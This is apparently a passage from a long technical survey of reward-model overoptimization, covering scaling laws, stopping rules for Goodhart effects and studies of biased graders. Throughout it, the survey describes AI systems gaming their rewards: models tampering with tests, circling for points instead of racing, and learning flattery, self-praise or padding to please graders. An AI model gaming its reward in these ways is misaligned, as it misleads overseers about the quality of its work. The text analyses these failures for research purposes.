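Gao et al. don't expect their results to capture adversarial Goodhart, because their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately. They warn that the curves may break down once models can do this, so a smooth curve measured on a weaker model doesn't rule out a sudden drop in a stronger one. The warning deserves some weight, because the best-of-n formula was tested only with GPT-3-era policies and only up to a tenth of the distance, in nats, that some reinforcement learning runs reach.

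This division is an interpretation of the fitted curves, and no experiment separated the four kinds. Noise with very heavy tails, or noise that is worst among bad answers, could also produce a fall. Gao and colleagues allow for noise that breaks their assumptions. For early stopping, the shape of the curve matters more than the kind of Goodhart failure it is attributed to.

A more serious limitation is that the gold model stands in for human judges. The experiment therefore measures the damage from imperfectly copying the gold model and leaves out any gap between the judges' choices and what people want. In an earlier experiment with human feedback, a robot hand learned to look as if it was grasping a ball without grasping it. If the judges are fooled, gold reward is only another proxy, and it can still be rising after true return has started to fall.

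### How far a given amount of data can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but could not state a clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied one in September 2026. If the reward model learns from M comparisons and the policy may move at most K nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

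√min(log M, K).

Both halves of the law follow from the fact that the best of n normal draws grows as √(2 log n). A policy that may move K nats can do about as well as picking the best of e^K answers, so its gain is proportional to √K. But M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and contain no information about the rest. However far the policy moves, it can't do better than the best of those 2M, so its gain is at most proportional to √log M. The lower of the two limits applies.

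The theory suggests setting the budget K near log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. A lower K leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a higher K risks over-optimization. Since p is hard to know, the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget than for setting one. For example, ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by about 2.3 nats. If the achievable gain is exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 40%.

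To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and drew up to 8,192 answers for each of 128 new questions. For each M they recorded the highest average gold reward at any n. For the smallest proxy, trained on noiseless comparisons, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, and a statistical test could not distinguish the two for that proxy, though it favoured √log M for the larger ones. The law also fit well when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

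In these tests, Aouad and colleagues measured the height of the peak but did not check whether its position moves with log(pM), so the advice on K rests on the theory. Drawing 8,192 answers moves the policy only 8 nats, while log M is 12.6 for the largest dataset. If p is close to 1, the recommended stopping point for that dataset is therefore outside the range they tested. They also reweighted the same pool of answers to imitate reinforcement learning and got similar results, but they did not train a policy.

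It is less clear what happens to gold reward past the budget. Aouad and colleagues write in their abstract that it may "plateau or degrade", but in their theory it can only flatten. The proxy in the theory is the expected gold reward given all the comparisons, so an answer gets an average score if the data contain no information about it. The policy's expected gold reward then equals its expected proxy reward, and a larger budget can't lower either. The experiments do not settle what happens with real reward models, because the law describes only the best point on each curve. Aouad and colleagues plot whole curves for some of the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies but do not report how much gold reward changes after the peak.

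The harm from stopping late depends on whether gold reward flattens or falls. If it only flattens, training for too long wastes computing time and inflates the reward model's score, but it doesn't make the policy worse, so there is little reason to search for the exact turning point. If gold reward falls, stopping late can lose all of the earlier gain.

A fall in gold reward seems more likely with the reward models that developers use. These models extrapolate to unfamiliar answers instead of reliably giving them an average score, and training pushes the policy toward the answers they overrate. Gao and colleagues measured a clear fall. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) also reports one, with gold reward in the first round of experiments dropping below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats. The plateau is probably what a well-calibrated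 reward model could achieve.

### Updating the reward model during training

If the harm comes from the policy moving away from the answers the reward model was trained on, another remedy is to update the reward model as the policy changes. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a general shift from fixed reward models to ones that change along with the policy.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, January 2026) traces one training collapse to a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing an apology. The policy learned to exploit this and kept apologizing until training collapsed. The flaw was in the reward model before policy training began, and it became harmful as the policy drifted toward filling its output with apologies.

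Huang and colleagues' remedy gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal activations it produces while processing an answer. They also update a small part of the reward model after each training step so that it adjusts as the policy changes. With Llama 3 8B as the policy, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, rose from 28.4% to 34.5%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. When they replaced the hidden states with random noise, the win rate was only 25.4%, so the information about the policy's current state seems to matter.

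The policy also moved further in KL divergence than it did with a fixed reward model, and still performed better. This suggests that part of the usual collapse comes from the reward model going out of date, and that a KL limit chosen for a fixed reward model would stop training too soon if the reward model were updated. But there was no gold model to measure the full curve of performance against KL divergence, so the turning point may only have moved to a higher KL divergence.

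The method also uses no new human labels. In each group of answers, it treats the one that the reward model scored highest as preferred and the one it scored lowest as rejected. If the reward model wrongly scores an apology highest, the update reinforces the mistake. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining can entrench errors more generally. A policy that has found a blind spot in the reward model fills the next round of training data with answers from it, and standard training does not account for how this affects the reward model. In their small-scale experiments, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true goal. They propose penalizing the policy for its influence on the reward model's next update, which gave better answers than standard retraining in a test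 with Llama-3.2-1B.

Collecting fresh judgements in each round is more expensive but more reliable. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for it. If a and b stay the same and the total distance divides equally among k rounds, the gold reward becomes

R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

Setting the slope to zero shows that the distance to the turning point and the peak gain both become k times as large. The paper notes that this growth can't continue forever, since the formula should fail when each round is very short.

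Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with fresh labels from a gold model and found smaller benefits. Retraining kept gold reward positive even at high KL divergence, and pooling the comparisons from every round worked best. But for most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four. Restarting the policy from its original version in each round gave the best results, whereas Gao and colleagues assumed in their calculation that each round continues from the last.

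Continuing from the previous round's policy went badly because the first round had already over-optimized it. These policies got worse again in the second round, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth, even though the reward model had improved. Their outputs had become less varied, so later training had a narrower range of outputs to learn from. Starting each round from a blend of earlier policies helped on average, but the worst runs still did not recover. A better reward model therefore doesn't reliably repair a policy that was trained for too long, and a developer who wants to be able to go back needs copies of the policy from before its gold reward peaked.

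## Small decision problems with a provably safe stopping point

To find the peak of a reward-model curve, developers have to measure gold reward along the way. For small decision problems, Karwowski and colleagues give a stopping rule that doesn't require measuring true return. It needs only an upper limit on how far the proxy may differ from the true reward. If that limit is right, the rule never lets true return fall, but it often stops a run that would have kept improving.

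### Policies as points in a polytope

The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. At each step, an agent takes an action, and its current state and action determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Return depends on the policy in a complicated way, because acting differently in one state changes which states the agent visits later. Karwowski and colleagues get around this by describing each policy by its *occupancy measure*. For every pair of a state and an action, this is the expected number of times the agent takes that action in that state, where a visit at step t counts as γ^t. If γ is 0.9, the counts add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 for every policy, and policies differ only in how they divide up the 10. Let η be the list of counts and R the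 list of rewards. The return is

J = η · R,

which is each count times its reward, added up.

The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a convex polytope, a flat-faced shape like a cube or pyramid but usually with far more than three dimensions. Its corners correspond to policies that always take the same action in a given state. With |S| states and |A| actions, the polytope has up to |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. With ten states and four actions, it can have 30 dimensions and about a million corners.

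Each reward function defines a direction in this space along which its return rises fastest. Karwowski and colleagues use projection to remove any part of a reward that points out of the space containing the polytope, since that part doesn't affect how policies compare. They then measure the gap between a proxy and the true reward as the angle between the two projected directions. The two rewards rank all policies identically at 0 degrees and in opposite orders at 180 degrees.

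### Why true return turns down

Suppose a cleaning robot encounters dirty and clean floors equally often, whatever it does. It can vacuum a dirty floor or pass it by, and polish a clean floor or leave it alone. Let x run from −1, where the robot never vacuums dirty floors, to 1, where it always does, and let y do the same for polishing clean floors. The polytope is then a square. The robot starts at the centre, where it vacuums each dirty floor and polishes each clean one with probability 1/2.

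The proxy is (1, 0.5), so the proxy return is x + 0.5y. The true reward is (1, −0.2), because polishing slightly wears down a clean floor. The angle between the two reward vectors is 38 degrees.

Steepest ascent moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. From the centre, it moves straight along (1, 0.5) until it reaches the edge of the square. There the robot always vacuums, so only more polishing can raise the proxy, and the path turns to run up the edge.

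| Point on the path | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0.5) | 1.25 | 0.9 |
| (1, 1) | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Polishing did harm from the first step, but the extra vacuuming more than made up for it. After vacuuming reached its limit, further steps only added harm. The same thing happened in the earlier example where quality hit a ceiling while polish kept growing.

In a larger problem, the path hits many faces of the polytope and changes direction at each one. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of movement never increases along the way. The path therefore bends further from the proxy's direction each time, and true return could start falling at any bend. Not every bend causes a fall. For example, if the robot's owner liked polished floors, true return would rise along both stretches.

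Garrabrant's circle example also goes wrong at the boundary of what is possible. But there the proxy and the goal are at right angles, and the early rise comes only from the correlation among the sampled points. In the polytope, the early rise comes from the angle between the rewards, which stays the same throughout. The robot's proxy is as wrong about polishing at the centre as at the edge. So true return can start to fall even if the optimizer never enters a region where the proxy is less accurate.

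### The stopping rule

Let α be the angle between the proxy and a step from one policy to another, and let θ be the largest angle we think possible between the proxy and the true reward. In the worst case, the angle between the step and the true reward is α + θ. The step then lowers true return if α + θ is more than 90 degrees, or equivalently if cos α < sin θ.

We can read cos α off the proxy, since it is the proxy gain per unit of movement divided by the length of the projected proxy. This gives Theorem 1 of Karwowski and colleagues. Some true reward within θ of the proxy is lower at B than at A exactly when

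(J₁(B) − J₁(A)) / ‖η_B − η_A‖ < sin θ · ‖MR₁‖.

Here J₁ is the proxy return, MR₁ is the projected proxy, and the double bars stand for length. We stop before the first step that satisfies this inequality, which is when the proxy's own returns have diminished past a threshold that depends on θ.

For the robot, the projected proxy has length √1.25 = 1.118. The first stretch gains 1.118 of proxy per unit of movement, and the stretch along the edge gains 0.5. With θ at 38 degrees, the threshold is 0.61 × 1.118 = 0.69. The gain along the edge is below this threshold, so the rule stops at (1, 0.5) and avoids losing 0.1 of true return to more polishing. This is the best point on the path but not the best policy, because always vacuuming and never polishing, which is off the path, would give a return of 1.2.

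The comparison in the paper's pseudocode is reversed, so the loop as printed would end immediately and return the starting policy. Implementations should use the inequality above (Corollary 1 in the paper) instead.

The formula is also wrong for angles above 90 degrees, although the theorem covers angles up to 180. The sine of 150 degrees equals the sine of 30 degrees, so a developer who entered 150 would get the same threshold as for a fairly good proxy, one 30 degrees from the true reward. If the true reward could be 150 degrees away, the first step might do harm, so the safe choice is not to start.

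The theorem applies to any two policies, so the check still works when training doesn't follow steepest ascent. In the opening section's example, where quality is hard to learn and polish is easy, true return fell immediately. The proxy gains 1.18 per unit of movement in that example, which is below the threshold of 1.34 for its 72-degree angle, so the rule correctly stops before the first step.

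Karwowski and colleagues also claim in Corollary 1 that the stopping point has the best worst-case true return of any policy on the path. This is not true in general. Suppose the robot starts at (0, −0.9), where it hardly ever polishes. The path meets the edge at (1, −0.4), and with θ at 38 degrees the rule stops there. If the true reward is (0.44, 0.92), which is also 38 degrees from the proxy but on the other side, the true return at that point is only 0.07. Going on to (1, 0.5) would raise it to 0.90. Under the original true reward, going on would lower the return from 1.08 to 0.90. The worst case is therefore 0.07 at the stopping point and 0.90 at (1, 0.5). The theorem does guarantee that true return never falls before the stop.

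### What stopping costs

Now suppose the robot's owner loves polished floors, so the true reward is (1, 0.9), about 15 degrees from the proxy. A developer who knows only that the angle is at most 38 degrees can't tell this owner from the one whose floors wear down, and has to stop at the same corner. True return is 1.45 there and would have reached 1.9 at the end of the path. Stopping therefore loses 0.45 with this owner, compared with the 0.1 it saves with the owner whose floors wear down. If the two owners were equally likely, optimizing to the end would be better on average.

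Karwowski and colleagues measured this trade-off in simulated problems small enough to solve almost exactly. They used grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff to avoid, branching trees, and random problems with up to 512 states. For each problem they drew two reward functions at random, took one as the true reward, and blended it with the other to make ten proxies at different distances from the true reward. They approximated the path of steepest ascent in two ways, because finding it exactly would have taken too long. One method adds a bonus for random behaviour and gradually reduces it. The other picks actions at random, with odds that increasingly favour the better ones.

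True return peaked and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 cases. The size of a fall is the peak true return minus the final value, on a scale where the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. Falls tended to be larger, and peaks earlier, when the proxy was further from the true reward. The number of states made no significant difference. The 19.3% depends on how the rewards were drawn and the proxies blended, so it isn't an estimate of how often real proxies fail.

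With the stopping rule, true return never fell in the cases that produced a result (numerical problems left 320 without one). The theorem guarantees this if θ is right, and these tests based θ on the actual angle between the two rewards. The amount of true reward the rule gave up compared with optimizing to the end is more informative. The table shows this amount for the method with the randomness bonus, and the other method gave similar results.

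| Type of problem | Average loss of true reward | Median loss | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% | 14% |
| Grid with a rewarded path | 41% | 36% | 62% |
| Plain grid | 29% | 21% | 21% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% | 49% |
| Random problem | 10% | 0.1% | 43% |

Averaged over all the cases, the rule lost about 26% of the true reward, while the fall it is meant to prevent happened in one case out of five. In every type of problem, the rule lost nearly all of the true reward in at least one case.

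Stopping early didn't always help, even where true return would have fallen without it. A line fitted to those cases shows stopping changing from a net loss to a net gain at a fall of about 0.2, a fifth of the distance between the worst policy and the best. The fit is loose, but small falls were much more common than large ones, so a developer who cares about average performance would usually do better to ignore the stopping rule in problems like these. The rule makes more sense where any fall would be unacceptable.

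A commenter on Karwowski and colleagues' blog post about the work pointed out another drawback. The path meets a face when the probability of some action reaches zero, so a rule that stops at an early face leaves most choices partly random. The robot that stops at (1, 0.5) still chooses at random on every clean floor, polishing it three times out of four. The guarantee covers average return, and a highly random policy can still do badly on a particular run.

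### When the bound on the angle is wrong

If the developer had set θ to 15 degrees for the robot whose polishing does harm, the threshold would have been 0.29. The rule would not have stopped at the corner, and true return would have dropped from 0.9 to 0.8. Any θ below 26.6 degrees has this effect. The developer would get no warning, because the proxy return is the same whichever reward is the true one.

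The drop can be far worse. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that can reach a valuable goal only by passing through an unpleasant state. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 20 and the unpleasant state gives a reward of −1. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to a waiting state with zero reward, where each attempt to leave has a 1 in 50 chance of success. The best policy is to keep repeating this cycle, which takes 52 steps on average and gives an average reward of 19/52 ≈ 0.37 per step.

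The proxy is identical except that it gives a reward of +1 in the unpleasant state instead of −1. A designer could easily make this mistake by rewarding progress towards the goal. The angle between the two rewards is only 5 degrees, measured on the share of time the agent spends in each state. Yet the policy that maximizes proxy return enters the unpleasant state and stays there, which earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to the shape of the polytope, which is so flat that a slight tilt of the reward moves the best point from one end to the other.

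Early stopping works very well here if θ is right. Starting from random choices, steepest ascent first reaches the policy that keeps going round and only then turns towards the unpleasant state. The rule stops at exactly the best policy if θ is between about 2 and 32 degrees, but continues to the worst policy if θ is 1 degree. A developer who had compared the two rewards in every state except the unpleasant one would have found perfect agreement and set θ to zero.

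An unnoticed exploit, such as a way for a coding model to tamper with its tests, causes the same problem, because the angle depends on all possible behaviour, including behaviour nobody has examined. In a comment on the blog post, John Wentworth objected that Goodhart's law is about generalization, not approximation. If a proxy is never off by more than ε anywhere, optimizing it loses at most 2ε of true value. In the standard examples, such as a Soviet nail factory that met its quota by making huge numbers of tiny, useless nails, the proxy was roughly right for familiar behaviour and badly wrong outside it.

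A member of the team largely accepted this. The paper's angle weights every state and action equally, but the policies that people observe visit only a few of them. Two rewards can therefore seem close on the observed behaviour even when the angle between them is large. So the theory covers Wentworth's cases, but only if the developer already knows that the angle is large.

Another commenter worried that the rule would stop training too soon to be useful. Suppose the proxy rewards Mario, the video game character, for moving right. One of the many possible true rewards is for falling into pits, and moving right at first makes that more likely too. To avoid lowering this reward, training would have to stop before Mario learned to jump over the first pit. Someone replied that a limit on the angle rules out a reward this contrary to the proxy. That is right, but the rule then depends entirely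 on the limit. The same person called finding one "a pretty big question" and didn't rate any of the existing ideas for doing so.

Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the way the proxy was learned, or from a sample of expensive expert judgements. They also sketch a procedure in which, whenever the rule would stop, the developer instead gets a better proxy with a smaller θ and continues. They prove that the procedure ends at the best policy if each θ is correct and the values shrink to zero, but they did not test it. Experts can also only identify an exploit if someone shows it to them.

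The rule also needs occupancy measures, which are hard to estimate in large problems. A language model has a different state for every text it might be continuing, so computing its occupancy measures exactly is infeasible.

### Optimizing for the worst case instead

Later papers have tended to use the geometry as an explanation and look elsewhere for remedies. Aouad and colleagues cite it but base their limit on optimization on the amount of preference data. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses a different model to prove that a sufficiently capable agent with an imperfect proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the goal. If the agent's capabilities are limited enough, however, a suitable proxy with only a little information can improve on the status quo.

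A language model's training can also change direction, as the robot's did. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) studies training that adds a reward for something easy, such as brevity, to a reward for correct answers. In its simplified model, each answer is aimed at correctness, brevity or neither. Training first removes the answers aimed at neither, and true reward rises. After that, the total reward can grow only if answers aimed at brevity replace those aimed at correctness. In the paper's example, true reward would be 0.83 if every answer were aimed at correctness, but training ends with every answer aimed at brevity, where true reward is 0.19.

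In experiments with real models, giving the easy reward less weight delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Li and colleagues got better results by changing the proxy to reward brevity only when the answer was correct. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model then solved 58% of problems within four attempts, compared with 22% when they simply added the two rewards. Fixing the proxy is better than stopping early here, as it is with the wild candidates in best-of-n, provided someone knows what is wrong with the proxy.

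When nobody knows, a developer can still choose the policy with the best worst-case return instead of stopping somewhere on the proxy's path. Karwowski and colleagues show how to do this in their setting. Split a policy's position η into a part along the proxy, of length η∥, and a part at right angles to it, of length η⊥. For θ below 90 degrees, the best policy in the worst case is the one that maximizes

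η∥ − tan θ · η⊥.

With θ at 38 degrees, this selects (1, 0.5) for the robot wherever it starts, so it avoids the trouble with Corollary 1.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, developed a version that works with neural networks. In place of an angle, they assume a known correlation r between the proxy and the true reward under a reference policy, such as the one that training starts from. They then maximize

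r·a − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − a²),

where a is the policy's proxy return, measured in standard deviations above the reference policy's. The χ² term measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, and it counts movement more heavily towards things that the reference policy seldom does. This is the same expression as before, up to a constant factor, with r as cos θ and a different way of measuring length. The change partly answers the complaint about equal weights, because a developer can estimate r from behaviour that actually occurs.

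The method picks the right policy in Marklund and colleagues' example. The two rewards have a correlation of 0.99 under a policy of random choices, but that policy spends only 2% of its time in the unpleasant state. The objective is therefore −0.60 for staying there, compared with 0.09 for the policy that keeps going round. In five simulated environments, Liu and colleagues' method got better worst-case returns than Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's earlier method for correlated proxies, which penalizes distance from the reference policy.

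The guarantee still depends on a correct value of r, and it covers only policies that limit themselves to actions the reference policy sometimes takes. The correlation does not limit how bad the true reward can be for behavior the reference policy never shows. The method can therefore discourage an exploit that the reference policy occasionally uses, but it offers no guarantee about one that training discovers later.

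## Graders that reward tone, wording or self-praise

Some graders reward a feature that tends to appear in good answers but doesn't make them good, such as a friendly closing line. This is causal Goodhart. Early stopping limits how often the model uses the feature, but it preserves a real gain only if training also improved something else.

### Three causal routes

Manheim and Garrabrant describe three ways an optimizer can act on a system and break the link between proxy and goal. These ways differ in whether true return rises at all.

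The optimizer may act on a shared cause of the proxy and the goal. Medical knowledge, for instance, might make a model's answers both more accurate and more confidently worded. If a grader rewards confident wording, training that adds medical knowledge raises the score and true return together. Once the model has learned all it can, any remaining differences in confidence are unrelated to accuracy, so true return levels off as the score keeps rising, or falls if the extra optimization does harm.

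Alternatively, the optimizer may act on an intermediary, something the goal influences and that in turn influences the proxy. Setting the intermediary directly raises the proxy but doesn't advance the goal. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes what is probably the best-known example. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, racing well leads players to hit targets along the course, which earns them points. OpenAI's agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there instead of finishing the race. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, but it scored 20% more than human players on average.

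Learning to steer helps with both racing and circling, so the agent may have raced better for a while before it found the lagoon, though OpenAI's post gives no learning curve. Stopping training during that period would have kept the steering skill, but circling in the lagoon would still have earned more reward than racing. DeepMind (2020) explains that the points for targets changed the best policy from racing to going in circles, which can happen when such rewards are not "potential-based". A potential-based reward gives points for moving forward and subtracts them for moving back, so a full circle earns nothing.

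The remaining way to raise the score is to change the measure itself, as a teacher does by altering grades. This doesn't raise true return either, and it lowers it if the manipulation takes time or space away from the real task.

### Choosing among answers and changing them

Garrabrant's test for causal Goodhart failure is whether it disappears under pure selection. *Goodhart Taxonomy* had no good AI example of this kind of failure, but graders that reward surface features now provide many. These graders also let us test whether best-of-n, which only samples from the model, is safer than training.

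Suppose half of a model's answers are good, 60% of the good answers and 40% of the poor ones end with a friendly line, and the grader rewards only that line. Best-of-10 almost always finds an answer with the line, and 60% of those are good. If training instead teaches the model to add the line to every answer, the line no longer correlates with quality, and only 50% of the answers are good.

Selection is better here only because the line was more common in good answers. If we swap the percentages, best-of-10 returns a good answer 40% of the time, which is worse than adding the line to every answer.

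Flattery can produce this second situation. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study prompts in which the user states a false belief, so any answer that agrees is wrong. They prove that best-of-n changes the frequency of agreement by

n · Cov(g, uⁿ⁻¹),

where g is 1 if an answer agrees and 0 if it doesn't, and u is the answer's percentile by proxy score. If agreeing answers are overrepresented near the top, drawing more candidates produces more agreement.

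Training with a KL penalty of weight β has a similar formula. The ideal optimum multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's proxy reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. So in theory, training also only reweights answers the model could already give. Under weak optimization, agreement grows if its covariance with reward is positive, which is the starting-slope test applied to flattery.

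Training can do more than reweight answers, because an update made on one answer also affects others. The model can learn the friendly line as a habit, detached from the answers it used to accompany. Best-of-n can't teach the model such a habit, and it also limits how often a rare feature can appear. If 1% of answers have a feature, best-of-16 returns it at most 15% of the time, since 85% of the time none of the 16 candidates has it. Best-of-n is therefore safer against rare features, but not against a common feature that the grader rewards and that tends to accompany bad answers.

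Shapira and colleagues tested how often graders prefer flattery by adding a wrong suggestion from the user to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The answers that endorsed the mistake earned a higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. When they ran best-of-n with an ordinary chat model, flattery increased with n on these prompts and decreased on the others.

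No single stopping point suits both groups, because the best n is 1 for the first and as large as the developer's compute allows for the second. A developer who stops where average performance peaks would still make the model more flattering on a large minority of questions. The average gap also predicts whether flattery will rise or fall only when optimization is weak. If a few agreeing answers have extremely high scores, flattery can fall at first and then rise.

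### Planting one bias at a time

Recent experiments on biased graders often use rubric-based reinforcement learning, in which a language model grades each answer against a written list of criteria. Such graders have several biases at once, and nobody can observe the true reward, so it is hard to tell when a bias starts to matter. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this with CHERRL, a test environment in which they plant a known bias. The proxy is

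clean reward + 0.5 × b,

where b is 1 if a second grader finds the planted feature and 0 otherwise. The clean reward, between 0 and 1, comes from a grader that applies the rubric with no bonus. That grader may have biases of its own, but its scores differed by only 0.095 on average from those that two of the researchers gave by hand.

Wang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. The grader gave a bonus for certain words or phrases (such as "empower", or "feel free" at the end of an answer), a warm tone, praise of the answer itself, or a rigid three-part format. The bonus is unrelated to quality, so a model that learns to earn it is manipulating the measure.

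They define *onset* as the first step at which two conditions hold. The average gap between proxy and clean reward must reach a threshold of 0.08 to 0.12, which means that 16 to 24% of all answers earn the 0.5 bonus. The feature must also appear in at least 15 to 30% of the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of these thresholds, took the most common result as the onset, and gave the earliest and latest as a range. Neither condition requires the clean reward to fall, so onset is only a rough guide to the turning point. In the runs with an onset, though, the clean reward generally flattened or fell afterwards while the proxy kept climbing.

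| Task | Bonus for | Onset step (range) | Odds ratio | Final benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Instructions | three-part format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | certain words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Health | self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| Health | certain words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 44.4 |
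| Health | warm tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 43.2 |

The untrained model scored 31.7 on the instruction benchmark and 42.8 on the health benchmark. Training without any bonus raised these scores to 33.3 and 47.4.

Early stopping can help most when the grader rewards self-praise. Training stays useful longest in that case, for more than 450 steps, but continuing does the most damage, and both self-praise runs ended well below the untrained model. Rewarding tone or wording leaves only about 70 to 115 useful steps. On the health task, those runs ended slightly above the untrained model but lost most of the 4.6 points that training without a bonus gained. Stopping at step 68 would keep the warm tone from spreading but give up whatever the model could have learned about health afterwards.

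Once a feature began to appear more often, it usually spread quickly. In the health run that rewarded certain words, the share of answers with the feature went from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. The three-part format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, and changing the size of the bonus made almost no difference to that pace. The format seems to have been hard for the model to write. When asked for it directly, the model succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

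Wang and colleagues also built an agent that estimates onset from the training logs without seeing the clean reward. Its estimates were within 20 steps of the true onset on average, but it used logs of finished runs. A general chat benchmark would have been a poor guide to when to stop. On Arena-Hard, which a language model grades, the self-praising model from the instruction task scored 10.5, while the model trained without a bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's grader has some of the planted biases.

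### Why tone and wording come early

Wang and colleagues attribute the timing to what they call the entanglement of a bias with the task. They looked at the first 60 steps, before any onset, and counted an answer as successful if its clean reward was above 0.5. The odds ratio in the table is the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. It is about 0.5 for self-praise, which was therefore more common in unsuccessful answers, and about 1 for tone on the health task.

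Training that reinforces successful answers also reinforces features that often appear in them. Such a feature becomes common early, and the grader's bonus for it then speeds its spread. Self-praise gets less of this help because rewarding good answers tends to make it less common, so the model has to learn separately that the grader rewards it.

Within each task, runs with a lower odds ratio had a later onset, but there were only three runs per task. The evidence across tasks is weaker than Wang and colleagues suggest. When they repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the three-part format had a higher odds ratio than the health wording but still had a much later onset. Onset probably also depends on how hard a feature is to produce and how rare it is at first. In two further runs, which rewarded a warm tone in instruction-following and the three-part format in health answers,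 the model never exploited the bonus. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of those features in those tasks.

If entanglement is even part of the explanation, timing alone can't separate real gains from false ones. Stopping early roughly works for self-praise, where the real gains tend to come early and the false ones late. But an entangled feature spreads while the answers are improving, so a model stopped in that period has both kinds of gain.

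Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found this mixture without planting anything. They trained a model with a weak grader and checked its decisions with three stronger ones. In the first 25-step window they measured, all three stronger graders rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak grader newly marked as met on medical questions, and 63% on science questions. Some of these must be random grading errors. Yet the medical model's score on HealthBench, a separate set of health questions, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 before slipping to 0.277 by step 450. A developer who refused to train on any false credit would have lost that improvement.

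Other runs have a clear peak to stop at. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) graded a model every 20 steps with both the training grader and a stronger one that cost 20 times as much. On science questions, the stronger grader's score peaked at 67.5 near step 200, then fell to about 46 by step 600. To reduce this decline, they ignored a random part of the rubric at each step so that the model couldn't rely on any one criterion. With about half the criteria dropped, the stronger grader's score still ended near 53. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a much higher score, but the developer would have had to pay for the stronger grader.

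### Length from the first steps

Longer answers can meet more of a grader's criteria, so length can rise from the start of training. In a medical run with a strong grader, Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers to HealthBench questions grew from 2,067 characters to 2,247 by step 25 and to 3,444 by the end. Answers to the researchers' own medical questions nearly tripled in length. The HealthBench score also rose, from 0.212 to a peak of 0.314 at step 375.

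On those medical questions, three frontier models grading with the rubric preferred the trained model 86% of the time. Without the rubric, the same three preferred the untrained model 78% of the time, finding the trained model's answers more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or unwanted content. A rubric score may therefore peak long after the answers best match what users want.

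*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that this incentive can be visible before training starts. It reports how the reward changed when an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases were edited. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, about the size of the change from a harmless paraphrase. Training against this reward raised the model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on doctor-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the doctors' criteria for the case.

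The trained model wrote four times as much as before, but the length did not cause the problem, since making its answers 42% shorter left the score on the doctors' criteria unchanged. Simply penalizing length would therefore repeat the grader's flaw of targeting a correlate instead of a cause.

### Changing what the grader pays for

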